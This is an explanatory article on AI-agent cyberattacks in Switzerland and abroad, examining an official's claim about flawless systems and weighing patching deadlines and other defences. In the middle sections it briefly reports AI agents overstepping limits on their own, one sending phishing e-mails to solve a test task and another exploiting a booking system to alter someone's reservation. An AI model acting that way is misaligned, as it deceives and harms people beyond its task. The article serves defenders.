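In its notice, the NCSC predicted both more successful attacks and a higher success rate. The number of successful attacks can rise even if the rate falls. For example, if attackers make 100 attempts and 10% succeed, they get into ten organisations. If agents let them make 1,000 attempts and only 3% succeed, they get into thirty.

The number of successful attacks will probably rise, because the tools are spreading, attempts are becoming cheaper, and many organisations still have weak passwords and unpatched software. It is less clear that a larger share of attempts will succeed. An agent that can change methods should do better than a scanner against the same target, but cheaper attempts also encourage attackers to try well-protected targets they would previously have left alone, which lowers the average success rate.

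The campaigns abroad cannot settle the matter, because the published figures rarely include both attempts and successes. Those for ConnectWise include how many tenants the attackers tried but not how many they entered, while those for South Korea include how many people had their data stolen but omit the institutions that kept the attackers out. Anthropic's 2025 report comes closest, with a small number of successes among about thirty targets. Anthropic could see failed attempts because they passed through its model, so its figures avoid much of the bias in the Swiss reports, which rely on victims coming forward. But a single campaign against hand-picked espionage targets is a poor guide to the attacks on Swiss cantons.

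Without a success rate for comparable attacks by people alone, the NCSC's expectation of a higher rate remains a plausible forecast.

### A shift without an "apocalypse"

Like the NCSC, the FBI and the Italian agency see a change. In its notice of 5 December, the FBI called ARTEX one example of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Andrea Quacivi, the director of the Italian agency, warned executives in an appeal quoted by Sky TG24 that technological debt, meaning old systems that an organisation has put off replacing or updating, could now become "fatal". The three agencies' agreement is only limited evidence of a change, because such agencies exchange information and may rely on the same research by security companies.

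Schütz was calmer. According to Netzwoche, he told SRF that he did not expect a great "apocalypse" of attacks, but said that they were gaining speed and intensity. This is consistent with his agency's notice. An attack can be fatal to a company with neglected systems, and the number of successful attacks can rise considerably, without anything close to a national catastrophe.

So far, the Swiss figures fit his view. The cases that the NCSC had described by 7 December as attacks on critical infrastructure included only three hostile break-ins. Even before the first AI-agent case, operators were reporting about one serious attack a day. Agents may have played an unrecognised part in other attacks. The known cases also seem to have been less destructive than the worst that people fear. According to YAC News, the agency said in August that there had so far been no targeted cyber sabotage against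 critical infrastructure. Nothing it has published about the AI-agent cases suggests that this has changed.

The calmer view also has a weakness, because it rests on a few weeks of reports. After ARTEX left GitHub, researchers were finding roughly a thousand new consoles a week, though many soon went offline. If many of the new users are still learning how the software works, they may do more with it later than the November attacks suggest. The total number of mandatory reports over the coming months will be a better test than the number of confirmed AI-agent cases, because it does not depend on anyone recognising an agent.

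## Can an AI agent break into a system that has no flaw?

On the evening of 25 November 2026, a day after the NCSC announced the first Swiss cases, Schütz told SRF, "If there is no vulnerability, even an AI agent cannot get into a system." YAC News gives both the date and this English wording. Inside IT had run a headline with a "100%" success rate that morning, and the director's statement can be read as a reply to it, whether or not he meant it as one.

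Whether the sentence is true depends on what Schütz meant by "vulnerability". Constantin's headline uses "flaw" instead. SRF broadcasts in German, which has two common words for the idea. *Schwachstelle* can mean any weak point, while *Sicherheitslücke* usually means a gap in software. Both can be translated as "vulnerability", so the English doesn't show which he meant. YAC News quotes the sentence after a passage on weak passwords and known flaws, which suggests the broad meaning, but the outlet, not Schütz, chose that order.

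### The argument in steps

The argument has two premises. The first is that every intrusion uses some weakness in the target. The second is that AI agents find and use weaknesses faster than people do but don't create them. If both are true, an organisation that removes its weaknesses will keep out agents as well as human intruders.

The conclusion follows only if the organisation removes every weakness an intruder could reach. Suppose a company has ten weak points, and an intruder who tries one of them has a 30% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, an agent that tries all ten gets in with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Fixing five of them lowers that only to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The same repairs halve the risk from a hurried person who tries one of the ten places at random, from 30% to 15%. Against an attacker that tries every weak point, most of the benefit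 comes from the last few repairs.

The premise that agents don't create weaknesses has exceptions. The FBI found that intruders who used ARTEX created administrator accounts and added their own credentials to existing applications. If the owner fixes the original flaw but overlooks such an account, the intruder can come back. That doesn't refute Schütz, since the intruder needed a first way in. A harder case for him is an agent that attacks a supplier. The FBI also describes agents that used exposed cloud credentials to modify the infrastructure for distributing an iPhone app. If an agent tampers with an app before customers download it, it puts a new weakness on their phones, even though the original weakness was the app maker's.

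### Ways in that no patch closes

If "vulnerability" means a known software bug, Schütz's claim is false. An intruder can also get in by using someone's password, exploiting a wrong setting, deceiving an employee or going through a trusted supplier.

In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A login page that accepts the correct password from the wrong person is working as its programmers intended, so there is no bug to patch.

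Wrong settings are a similar problem. The ways in that the FBI observed included web APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, that didn't require a login. *Schweiz meldet erste Angriffe mit KI-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the UK NCSC's list of weaknesses that agents exploit. The list consists largely of problems like this: credentials left in stored program code, mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems automatically, default passwords, missing logins and weak APIs. A company could install every update on the day of its release and still have all of these problems.

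An agent can also get in by deceiving people, even when their computers have no bugs. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nächster Alarm* describes an AI that sent people phishing e-mails (messages that try to trick the recipient) because this seemed a way to solve a test task, although nobody had planned for it to do so. Human criminals already use phishing against people in Switzerland. In its report on the second half of 2025, the NCSC (BACS in German) described fraudulent search-engine advertisements that led to voice phishing, where the criminal telephones the victim, and real-time phishing, where the criminal uses the victim's login details as the victim types them. In "double phishing", criminals who have just deceived somebody use that incident to deceive the same person again by telephone.

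Victims have the least control over attacks that come through their suppliers. The FBI found that ARTEX users had compromised a vendor's credentials and then entered other organisations that trusted the vendor's accounts. ConnectWise's customers were exposed in a similar way, because its backup service had standing permission to enter their Microsoft 365 tenants. Even a customer with excellent passwords and no missing patches would still depend on how well the supplier protects its credentials.

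### If a flaw is any weakness at all

In the broad sense, Schütz's claim is true almost by definition. After a break-in, people call whatever let the intruder in a weakness, even if nobody would have called it that the day before. An employee who believed a convincing telephone call becomes a "human weakness", and a supplier's access becomes a "weakness in the supply chain". No break-in could disprove the claim, so companies can't use it to judge how safe they are.

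Its practical value depends on whether anyone can keep a system free of weaknesses, which is very hard when people use the system. The form system at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), for example, had to accept files from strangers. Staff have to log in to their webmail, so attackers can try to steal their logins. Even a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its specification requires would not help if the administrator chose an easily guessed password such as "admin". Disconnecting the system from the internet would remove many of the risks, but it would also prevent people from applying for scholarships online.

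Some weaknesses also exist only in combination. CSIRT Italia observed agents chaining flaws that do little harm individually, according to Cornelißen. In the invented break-in at the music school, the welcome message explained how to connect from home, which would not usually count as a flaw. It became part of one because the agent could also guess a teacher's password and the records server lacked a patch. An IT manager who checks systems one at a time could approve each of them and miss the route through all three.

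Security agencies sometimes use a meaning between these two. In its forecast of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the UK NCSC wrote of "flaws in the underlying code or configuration". This meaning covers the API without a login but not the deceived employee, so Schütz's claim would still be false but would have fewer counterexamples.

A more useful question for a company is how many break-ins depend on weaknesses that could have been found and removed with ordinary care. On this question, the evidence favours Schütz. On 24 November, the day of the Swiss announcement, the UK NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). This is better evidence than anything in the brief Swiss notice because the agency was describing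 incidents in several sectors.

Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made much the same point three weeks earlier. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale. The Bundesrat concluded in December 2025 that AI speeds up existing trends in cybersecurity without changing the fundamentals, according to the Swiss NCSC's *Report on the influence of artificial intelligence in cybersecurity* (2025). It reached that conclusion almost a year before the first confirmed Swiss cases, so the conclusion isn't evidence of how those attackers got in.

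These agencies see only the cases that victims notice, report and manage to explain. An intrusion through an unknown flaw is harder to notice and much harder to explain. Familiar weaknesses are therefore probably somewhat over-represented in the agencies' cases, though "nearly everything" would be wrong only if there were a great many hidden cases.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

A system with no known flaw may still have flaws. A bug can go unnoticed for years after the code is written. A clean result from a vulnerability scanner means only that it found none of the flaws on its list. The dental practice could have every patch installed and good passwords everywhere, and its booking form could still contain a ten-year-old mistake that lets strangers read the patient records.

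An agent can also exploit unpublished flaws. The FBI's list of ways in includes injection flaws, in which a website treats text typed into a form as a command to its database. Programmers have been making this mistake for decades, and any new application can contain its own instance of it. If a company wrote the application itself, the flaw probably isn't on any public list, and no manufacturer will issue a patch. The UK NCSC's remark that no exploited weakness is "new or novel" is therefore best read as referring to kinds of weakness. Agents could still have found particular bugs that nobody had found before.

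An AI agent may exploit a flaw even when nobody has asked it to attack anything. Netzwoche's *KI-Agent hackt Buchungssystem auf eigene Faust* (2026) describes an agent in Australia that exploited a vulnerability in a booking system and altered another person's reservation while pursuing a goal somebody had given it.

The strongest recent evidence comes from a hacking range, a simulated network for trying out attacks, built by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models. Designers usually plant flaws in such ranges for the attacker to find, but AISI's hardest range had no planted flaws. Two AI models have now solved it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. They must have used unintended weaknesses, either unknown bugs or wrong settings. This doesn't contradict Schütz in the broad sense, because the range evidently did have weaknesses,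 but it shows that his sentence gives little comfort to an owner who merely believes that a system has none.

The UK NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". In the agency's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh writes that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Solving a cyber range doesn't show how often the same models would get into a working company's network. Attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose cheap models over the most capable ones. That gives defenders some time, but probably not much, because cheap models tend to gain the best models' capabilities soon afterwards.

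### From finding flaws to fixing them

Defenders can use the same ability to find bugs before attackers do, and they are finding many. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone, according to Horne's speech as quoted by Martin. But a flaw stays open until someone fixes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI finds 5,000 flaws and its owner reports them to the people who maintain the software. If they have fixed 200, the other 4,800 are still open.

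A backlog like this can build up because a maintainer has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a correction, make sure it doesn't break anything else, and release it. An AI can help with each step, but somebody still has to take responsibility for software that other people rely on.

Attackers have fewer people to satisfy than software maintainers do. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, opened his argument that AI favours attackers with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. An attacker whose code fails can try again, whereas a maintainer's faulty fix may break a hospital's booking system.

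Until a patch exists, any reported flaw can become a zero-day if an attacker finds it independently. If attackers found only 1% of the 4,800 open flaws in the example, they would have 48 zero-days. Independent discovery is surely more likely now that attackers and defenders can search the same code with similar models. When finding a flaw took a rare expert several months, it could stay hidden simply because nobody had time to look.

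The UK NCSC expects the hidden flaws to be found in quick succession. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. By early November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as discoveries, according to Martin. Attackers may not need the new flaws yet. If their agents can get into plenty of organisations with default passwords, they have little reason to spend money looking for unknown bugs.

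The NCSC gives no sign that attackers used zero-days in the Swiss cases. Its notice lists default or easily guessed passwords and "known vulnerabilities" as examples of what "such AI agents" exploit. This describes such agents in general, although YAC News presents it as how the agents got into the Swiss systems. The notice therefore doesn't rule out a zero-day in one of the cases. USI has said that the attackers used a vulnerability in its form software, but not whether a patch was available at the time.

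### Sound advice and an unfair share of the blame

Schütz's statement is easiest to defend as advice about where companies should direct their effort. A company can't control which model an attacker connects to ARTEX or recall the copies already in circulation, but it can change a default password immediately. A manager who believes that AI agents can get in anywhere may give up, or may spend the year's security budget on a product marketed as "AI defence" while the webmail still accepts "admin" as a password. Following Schütz's advice, that manager would instead make repairs that also keep out human intruders.

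The December figures support this use of it. Agents failed against five of the six cantonal authorities they attacked and against both financial companies, according to the breakdown in Inside IT. Those seven organisations almost certainly had flaws, so the agents probably either didn't find them or found them and couldn't get any further. An intruder needs a flaw, but may still fail when there is one. An organisation can therefore benefit from Schütz's advice long before it has followed it completely, although the example with ten weak points suggests that following only part of it may help less than it seems to.

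The best objection is that the statement puts the burden on the victims. A break-in also requires an attacker, and ARTEX can do nothing without a language model, but Schütz named only the condition that the victim is supposed to control. This was natural for someone who was speaking to possible victims and whose office doesn't prosecute attackers. But a listener could easily conclude that USI and the others were careless, which the published facts don't show.

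Victims often don't control whether their software has a flaw. A dental practice can't inspect the code of its booking software, and wouldn't know what to look for if it could. The software's maker can inspect it, and the NCSC's rules reflect this, since the office normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw the office has learned of. Until the fix arrives, customers may be running software with a flaw that the office and the manufacturer know about but the customers can't patch.

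Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has accused companies that sell access to AI models of a lax attitude to IT security and considers the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. Stricter providers would make attacks more difficult and expensive, but Schütz's advice would still be necessary because an attacker can switch to another model.

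The objection about unknown flaws is harder to answer. In the narrow sense, the statement is false, and in the broad sense, it applies only to systems that nobody knows how to build. Still, most of the AI-agent break-ins that authorities have described so far used weaknesses that the victim or a supplier could have removed by ordinary means, so removing such weaknesses will keep out many of today's agents. This could change if models like the two that solved AISI's range become cheap enough for ordinary criminals. More break-ins would then begin with a flaw that the victim couldn't have known about, and victims would depend more on how quickly software makers can produce a patch and on limiting what an intruder can reach before the patch arrives.

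## Why patch within 24 hours, and can organisations do it?

After a software maker releases a patch, the flaw stays open on each customer's systems until the customer installs it. In its notice of 24 November, the NCSC advised companies in Switzerland to install critical security updates for systems accessible via the internet "as soon as possible, but no later than 24 hours after release". Because the 24 hours start at release, a company that hears of the update the next morning has already lost much of that time.

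The NCSC recommends patching within 24 hours but cited no law requiring this. The fines in the Information Security Act are for failing to report an attack, not for leaving a patch uninstalled. No general Swiss rule appears to require companies to patch within a day, though an insurer, customer or industry regulator may set its own deadline. After a break-in, a court might also use the official advice to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

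The NCSC did not define "critical" in the notice. Most companies will probably use the software maker's rating or the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 and labels those scoring 9.0 or higher critical.

### How a day compares with a month

The danger lies in the time during which a working attack exists and the system still has the flaw. Let *p* be the number of hours from the patch's release to its installation, and *e* the number of hours from its release to the first working attack. The exposed time is then

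*W* = max(0, *p* − *e*)

If a company installs the patch before anybody has a working attack, *p* − *e* is negative and the exposed time is simply zero. If attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out, as with a zero-day, *e* is negative and the exposed time is longer than *p*. The values in this table are illustrative:

| Invented case | *e* | *p* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack after 6 hours, patch installed after a day | 6 | 24 | 18 hours |
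| Attack after 6 hours, patch installed after 30 days | 6 | 720 | 714 hours |
| Zero-day attacked 48 hours before the patch, patch installed after a day | −48 | 24 | 72 hours |

A company that waits a month to patch is exposed about forty times as long as one that patches within a day. In the zero-day case, 48 of the 72 hours passed before a patch was available, and a patching deadline cannot shorten that wait.

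An exposed system is compromised only if an attacker finds it. If attacks arrive at random, once every *m* hours on average, the chance of at least one during the exposed time *W* is 1 − exp(−*W*/*m*). With one attack every 100 hours on average, the chance is about 16% for the company that patches within a day, more than 99.9% for the one that waits a month, and 51% in the zero-day case.

AI agents can increase the risk by lowering both *e* and *m*. A language model can help attackers work out from an update which flaw it fixes, which lowers *e*. Agents also make attempts cheaper and therefore more frequent, which lowers *m*. If attacks came every 25 hours instead of every 100, the company that patches within a day would have a 51% chance of being attacked before it patched. To get back to 16%, it would have to install the patch about ten and a half hours after release. The deadline needed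 to keep the risk at a given level therefore depends on *e* and *m*, and 24 hours is a round number, far below the usual patching times, that at least some organisations can meet.

### How fast attackers and defenders are

The median time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from 840 days in 2018 to under two days, according to figures from the security company Checkmarx cited by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*.

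The real change is probably smaller than that. The median can include only flaws that attackers have exploited, and a flaw disclosed this spring can't yet have gone 840 days before its first attack. If Checkmarx grouped the flaws by year of disclosure, the recent years are still missing flaws that will be exploited later, and their median will rise as those are added.

A count by the security company VulnCheck seems less open to this problem, because it started from exploitation reported in a single quarter, whatever the age of the flaw. According to BISS Ltd's *Attackers move fast. Are you patching fast enough?*, VulnCheck counted 159 known exploited flaws in the first quarter of 2025, and almost 30% of them were under attack within 24 hours of disclosure. If a patch had come out at the moment of each disclosure, a company that always took the full 24 hours to install it would have been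 exposed to almost 30% of these flaws and would have closed the rest in time. Tools such as ARTEX were not yet available in early 2025, so the share may well be higher now.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's alert *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent* (2026) is more recent but less precise. The agency observed attackers exploiting "some" flaws within 48 hours of the release of a patch or of advice on limiting the damage.

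Defenders are much slower. The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on it in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. These figures come from the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, which Heaton compares with 32 days previously. With *p* at 43 days and *e* at two days, the exposed time is 41 days. (This is only a rough guide, since the two medians come from different sets of flaws.)

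Counting the time to "full" resolution may make defenders look slower than they are where speed matters most. A company that patches its webmail within a day but needs six weeks to reach the last laptop would count as taking six weeks. But public bodies have also been slow to fix internet-facing systems. A British government service alerts them to weaknesses in these systems and follows each case until it is fixed. According to a post on longform.social, the service cut the time to fix flaws in the domain name system, the internet's address book, from 50 days to 8. For other flaws, the time fell from 53 days to 32, which is still a month longer than the NCSC recommends.

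Faster patching can also prevent only some breaches. In Verizon's data, about 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which made this the most common way in for the first time. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password.

### Deadlines in other countries

The most detailed rules are in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June that binds US federal civilian agencies. It gave them 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting its deadlines. One reason CISA gave for the change was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

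The deadline depends on whether the affected system is reachable from public networks, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total control. Under the decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, the deadline is three days for a flaw that meets at least three of these criteria. For other flaws, it is 14 days, 60 days or, for the least urgent, the next major upgrade.

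If a flaw in the dental practice's booking form let any stranger copy all the patient records, and attackers could automate the theft, the practice would have three days to patch the flaw, even if nobody had exploited it yet. Under the NCSC's advice, it would have one day.

British advice has tightened quickly. The UK NCSC's earlier guidance suggested five days for routine updates to internet-facing services, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. By May 2026, the NCSC was telling organisations to patch critical flaws immediately if attackers were already exploiting them, especially on internet-facing systems, Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reported. On 1 December, a week after the Swiss notice, the NCSC called for patching "in hours", according to KBY Technologies. Adkins's *How quickly should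 you install security updates?* notes that Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme, still allows 14 days for critical and high-risk fixes.

The Australian agency's November alert did not specify a number of hours, but told organisations to patch faster and to expect shorter timeframes. The October 2021 version of its 2011 guidance, *Assessing Security Vulnerabilities and Applying Patches*, allowed two weeks to patch internet-facing services, or 48 hours if an exploit existed.

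The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires cloud providers, data centres and some other digital companies to apply patches within a "reasonable time", which it does not define in hours or days. The companies may skip a patch if it would do more harm than good, provided that they document why.

| Authority | Time allowed for serious flaws on internet-facing systems | Status |
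|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 24 hours for critical updates | Recommendation to companies |
| United States | 3 days if at least three of the four criteria apply | Binding on federal civilian agencies |
| United Kingdom | "Hours", or 14 days under Cyber Essentials | Advice, and a condition of certification |
| Australia | No number in the November 2026 alert; 48 hours in 2021 if an exploit existed | Advice |
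| European Union | A "reasonable time" | Binding on certain digital companies |

Switzerland's 24-hour limit is the shortest of those that give a fixed number, but it is a recommendation to everyone, and such a short limit is easier to recommend than to impose. The American deadline, which is binding, is three days.

### A hundred thousand flaws a year

By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). That is more than 300 a day. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). AI accounts for much of the increase. The UK NCSC had warned of such a rise in May, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

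No company has to install 300 patches a day, because none uses all the affected software, and one monthly Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes that a computer installs in a single step. A company's workload depends more on how many separate products it runs, and how many of them it has to update by hand, than on the number of flaws.

Attackers also exploit only a small share of flaws, which Clubic reports has stayed near 1.4%. Of the 300 or so new flaws a day, that is perhaps four or five. A company that knew which ones they would be could skip almost all urgent patching.

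Unfortunately, a company can be certain of this only after attackers have struck somebody. Suppose a flaw enters a catalogue of exploited flaws 30 hours after its patch is released, and a company that waited for the listing installs the patch 12 hours later. Then *p* is 42. If the first attack comes six hours after the release, the company is exposed for 36 hours, twice as long as under the 24-hour rule. Sorting by actual exploitation works well for the backlog of older flaws, but poorly in the first day or two after a patch is released, when the NCSC wants companies to act.

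CISA's approach avoids much of this delay because a flaw can get the three-day deadline before anyone has exploited it. It also spares agencies a lot of work. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws got the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. But this agency may not be typical, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

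The Swiss advice also distinguishes between flaws, since its 24-hour limit covers only critical updates to internet-facing systems. This excludes some dangerous flaws. The limit would not apply to a flaw that the software's maker rated only "high", even if an attacker were already exploiting it. It also would not have applied to the records server in the invented break-in at the music school, because outsiders couldn't connect to that server directly. The American table sets a three-day deadline even for a flaw on an internal system if attackers already exploit it, can automate the attack and can gain total control.

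A company could combine the two approaches fairly easily. On exposed systems, it would have 24 hours to install critical updates and fix any flaws that attackers are known to be using. It would prioritise everything else by risk. This is better than a 24-hour limit for everything, which nobody could meet, and better than waiting for proof of exploitation.

### Weekends, faulty updates and machines that can't stop

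If a patch comes out at six on a Friday evening and a small firm's IT provider installs it as soon as work starts at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours have passed. If the first attack comes six hours after the patch is released, the firm is exposed for 56 hours. A large bank has staff on duty on Saturday, but a company with one IT manager would need to pay somebody to be on call or accept that it can't always meet the deadline at weekends.

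IT providers have to repeat the work for each client. If a provider has two technicians and sixty small firms as clients, and an update takes half an hour per firm, the job takes thirty hours, or nearly two working days for each technician. The last clients in the queue miss the deadline even if the technicians work as fast as they can. Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026), a business association, warned in May that many mid-sized organisations and their IT providers still need 14 days to patch, and that attackers no longer give them that long.

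Bigger organisations have more staff but also more systems and more people who must approve a change. A dental practice whose booking software updates itself overnight may therefore patch faster than a ministry. Beardsley wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted whether more than a hundred US agencies could meet even a three-day deadline. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, by the law firm Wiley, calls that deadline "extremely aggressive".

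Testing patches also takes time, and companies have good reason to do it. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update changed the data that CrowdStrike's security software uses to detect attacks rather than patching a flaw, but a bad patch installed on every machine at once could cause similar crashes.

Waiting to patch an exposed system is usually riskier than patching at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critical update in fifty causes an outage and that attacks come on average once every 1,000 hours. A company that tests for a week instead of patching within a day is exposed for 144 more hours. It has a 13% chance of being attacked in those hours, against a 2% chance of an outage if it patches at once. Staff can often reverse a faulty update within a day, but nobody can take back stolen patient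 records. The balance may be different for a hospital, where an outage can delay treatment. Organisations can compromise by updating one machine, watching it for a few hours and then updating the rest. This still fits into 24 hours if staff are available to do it.

Operational technology is harder to patch within 24 hours. A waterworks can't stop its pumps whenever a supplier publishes an update, so engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance. The UK NCSC's rule is to install updates by default, but Security Affairs reported that it makes exceptions for safety-critical systems. The Swiss advice applies to operational technology only if it is reachable from the internet, in which case the operator should first ask why it is exposed.

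### Waiting for the supplier

The 24-hour limit does not help with a flaw that has no patch yet. The American deadline has the same gap because, as Wiley's lawyers point out, it assumes a fix is already available. Old products may never get one. The UK NCSC advises replacing such products or bringing them back into support, which is sensible but takes far longer than a day.

Many companies also don't install their own patches. If the dental practice rents a booking form that runs on a software company's servers, the practice can only ask whether the company has applied the update. The Australian alert therefore tells organisations to confirm that their suppliers can promptly patch the systems they manage. In Computer Weekly, the UK NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse gave larger organisations similar advice about commercial suppliers and open-source software. A dental practice has little power to insist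 on prompt patching, since a supplier with thousands of customers won't rewrite its contract for one.

The US government can impose patching deadlines on its cloud suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gave providers until 7 December to adopt rules that match CISA's directive. The Swiss advice addresses companies as users of software, and it would be more effective if their suppliers worked to the same time limit.

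### If the patch has to wait

Automatic updates let many small firms install patches at night and on weekends, when nobody is working. Some products also support "hot patching", which applies an update without a restart. The UK NCSC recommends both where possible. An automatic update may be faulty, but that risk is usually worth taking for a website or webmail server that nobody would otherwise touch until Monday. Somebody still has to check that the update worked, since it can fail without anyone noticing.

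A company that can't patch in time can take the system offline. In the formula, this has the same effect on new attacks as installing the patch early. Suppose a warning and a patch come out together, and the first attack comes six hours later. If the dental practice switches off its booking form after two hours, the exposed time is zero, even if the supplier's technician doesn't arrive until Tuesday. Having patients telephone in the meantime is a minor inconvenience for a dentist, but an online shop would lose its sales and a university might have to extend an application deadline.

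Between these options, a company can shield the system by restricting who can reach it or by filtering out requests that match the known attack. Restricting access is more reliable because an agent can vary its requests until one gets past a filter. The Australian alert recommends restricting exposure and using temporary controls in cases like this, but only until the organisation has fixed the flaw.

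Permanently removing a system from the internet also saves work. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculated that this can move 76.7% of the associated flaws to longer American deadlines. Tenable sells products for managing such exposure, and the figure covers all the flaws in a large CISA dataset, not those of a typical company. Even so, the way the deadlines work makes many flaws less urgent when strangers can't reach the system. A small firm with three exposed systems also has a much better chance of patching them all in a day than one with thirty.

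Patching slightly late is much better than giving up on the deadline. The firm that patched on Monday morning was exposed for 56 hours, 92% less than the 714 hours for a company that waits a month. The firm should still check whether anybody got in over the weekend, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. CISA requires such a check for the most dangerous flaws that attackers are known to exploit, but the Swiss advice on patching does not include one.

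## What do the other recommended measures stop?

Besides patching, the NCSC recommended five other measures on 24 November: exposing fewer systems to the internet, requiring multi-factor authentication or passkeys, restricting access rights, watching for unusual behaviour and running regular penetration tests. They matter most when patching can't help, because no patch exists or because the intruder has somebody's password. Neither the NCSC's notice nor CISA's alert, which recommends much the same, gives figures for how many attacks any of these measures would stop.

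Agents switch methods when a defence stops one, so a measure that blocks only one method is much less useful than it used to be. In the earlier example of a break-in with four steps and five methods per step, the agent had a 48% chance of success. Blocking one method at one step lowers that only to about 44%, while blocking all five at that step lowers it to zero.

### Exposing fewer systems

If a company takes a system off the internet, strangers can no longer find it or attack it directly. This works even if the system has a flaw nobody knows about, and no matter how fast an agent is.

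Agents also make the measure more valuable. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues for "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to the functions people need for their work. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only automated scans. Agents make it practical to search anybody's old interfaces, forgotten web addresses and even archived copies of a website.

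The company first has to know what it has online. The FBI recommends an inventory that includes supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and applications that individual departments set up for themselves. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, quoted in Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert*, wants each system to have a named owner, because flaws stay open if nobody knows who should fix them.

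Some systems have to stay public, such as the dental practice's booking form and the form system at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI). The measure also doesn't protect against a supplier who already has access.

### Geo-blocking and allow lists

If a system has to stay online, the NCSC suggests restricting who can connect to it, for example with geo-blocking or an allow list. Geo-blocking rejects connections from certain countries, while an allow list rejects connections from any address not on it. The two differ greatly in how well they protect against an agent.

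Geo-blocking stops crude scanners and makes the logs easier to read, but it may delay a capable agent only briefly. An attacker abroad can rent a server in Switzerland or send traffic through somebody else's computer there. The FBI found scripts on attackers' servers that guessed passwords through such intermediaries, and ReversingLabs saw ARTEX agents replace blocked addresses within minutes. A university that blocked foreign addresses would also turn away foreign applicants.

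Blocking the addresses of known attackers has a similar weakness. The FBI published 102 addresses with its December notice (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). But it told organisations to check them before blocking any, because cloud providers reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now have one.

Switching to a new address doesn't get an agent past an allow list unless that address is on the list. The agent would first have to break into a listed computer or network, perhaps the IT provider's. An allow list suits an administration page that three technicians use, but not a booking form that has to accept any patient.

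### A second proof at login

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides the password, such as a code from the user's phone. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device. The device proves to the website that it has the key without revealing it, and the passkey works only with the genuine site. Both measures interrupt the "getting in" stage. At the music school, the guessed password alone would not have been enough to log in if the webmail and the home connection had required MFA.

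The NCSC recommends MFA or passkeys on all internal resources reachable from the internet, "consistently and without exception". Any exception is a risk because an agent can try every login page, including one that somebody forgot.

The NCSC treats codes and passkeys as alternatives, but codes are vulnerable to real-time phishing, in which an attacker captures the code along with the password and uses both before the code expires. Passkeys don't have this weakness. CISA is stricter and asks for "phishing-resistant" MFA, which includes passkeys. It also asks organisations to remove old login methods, some of which let an intruder skip the second check by accepting a password alone.

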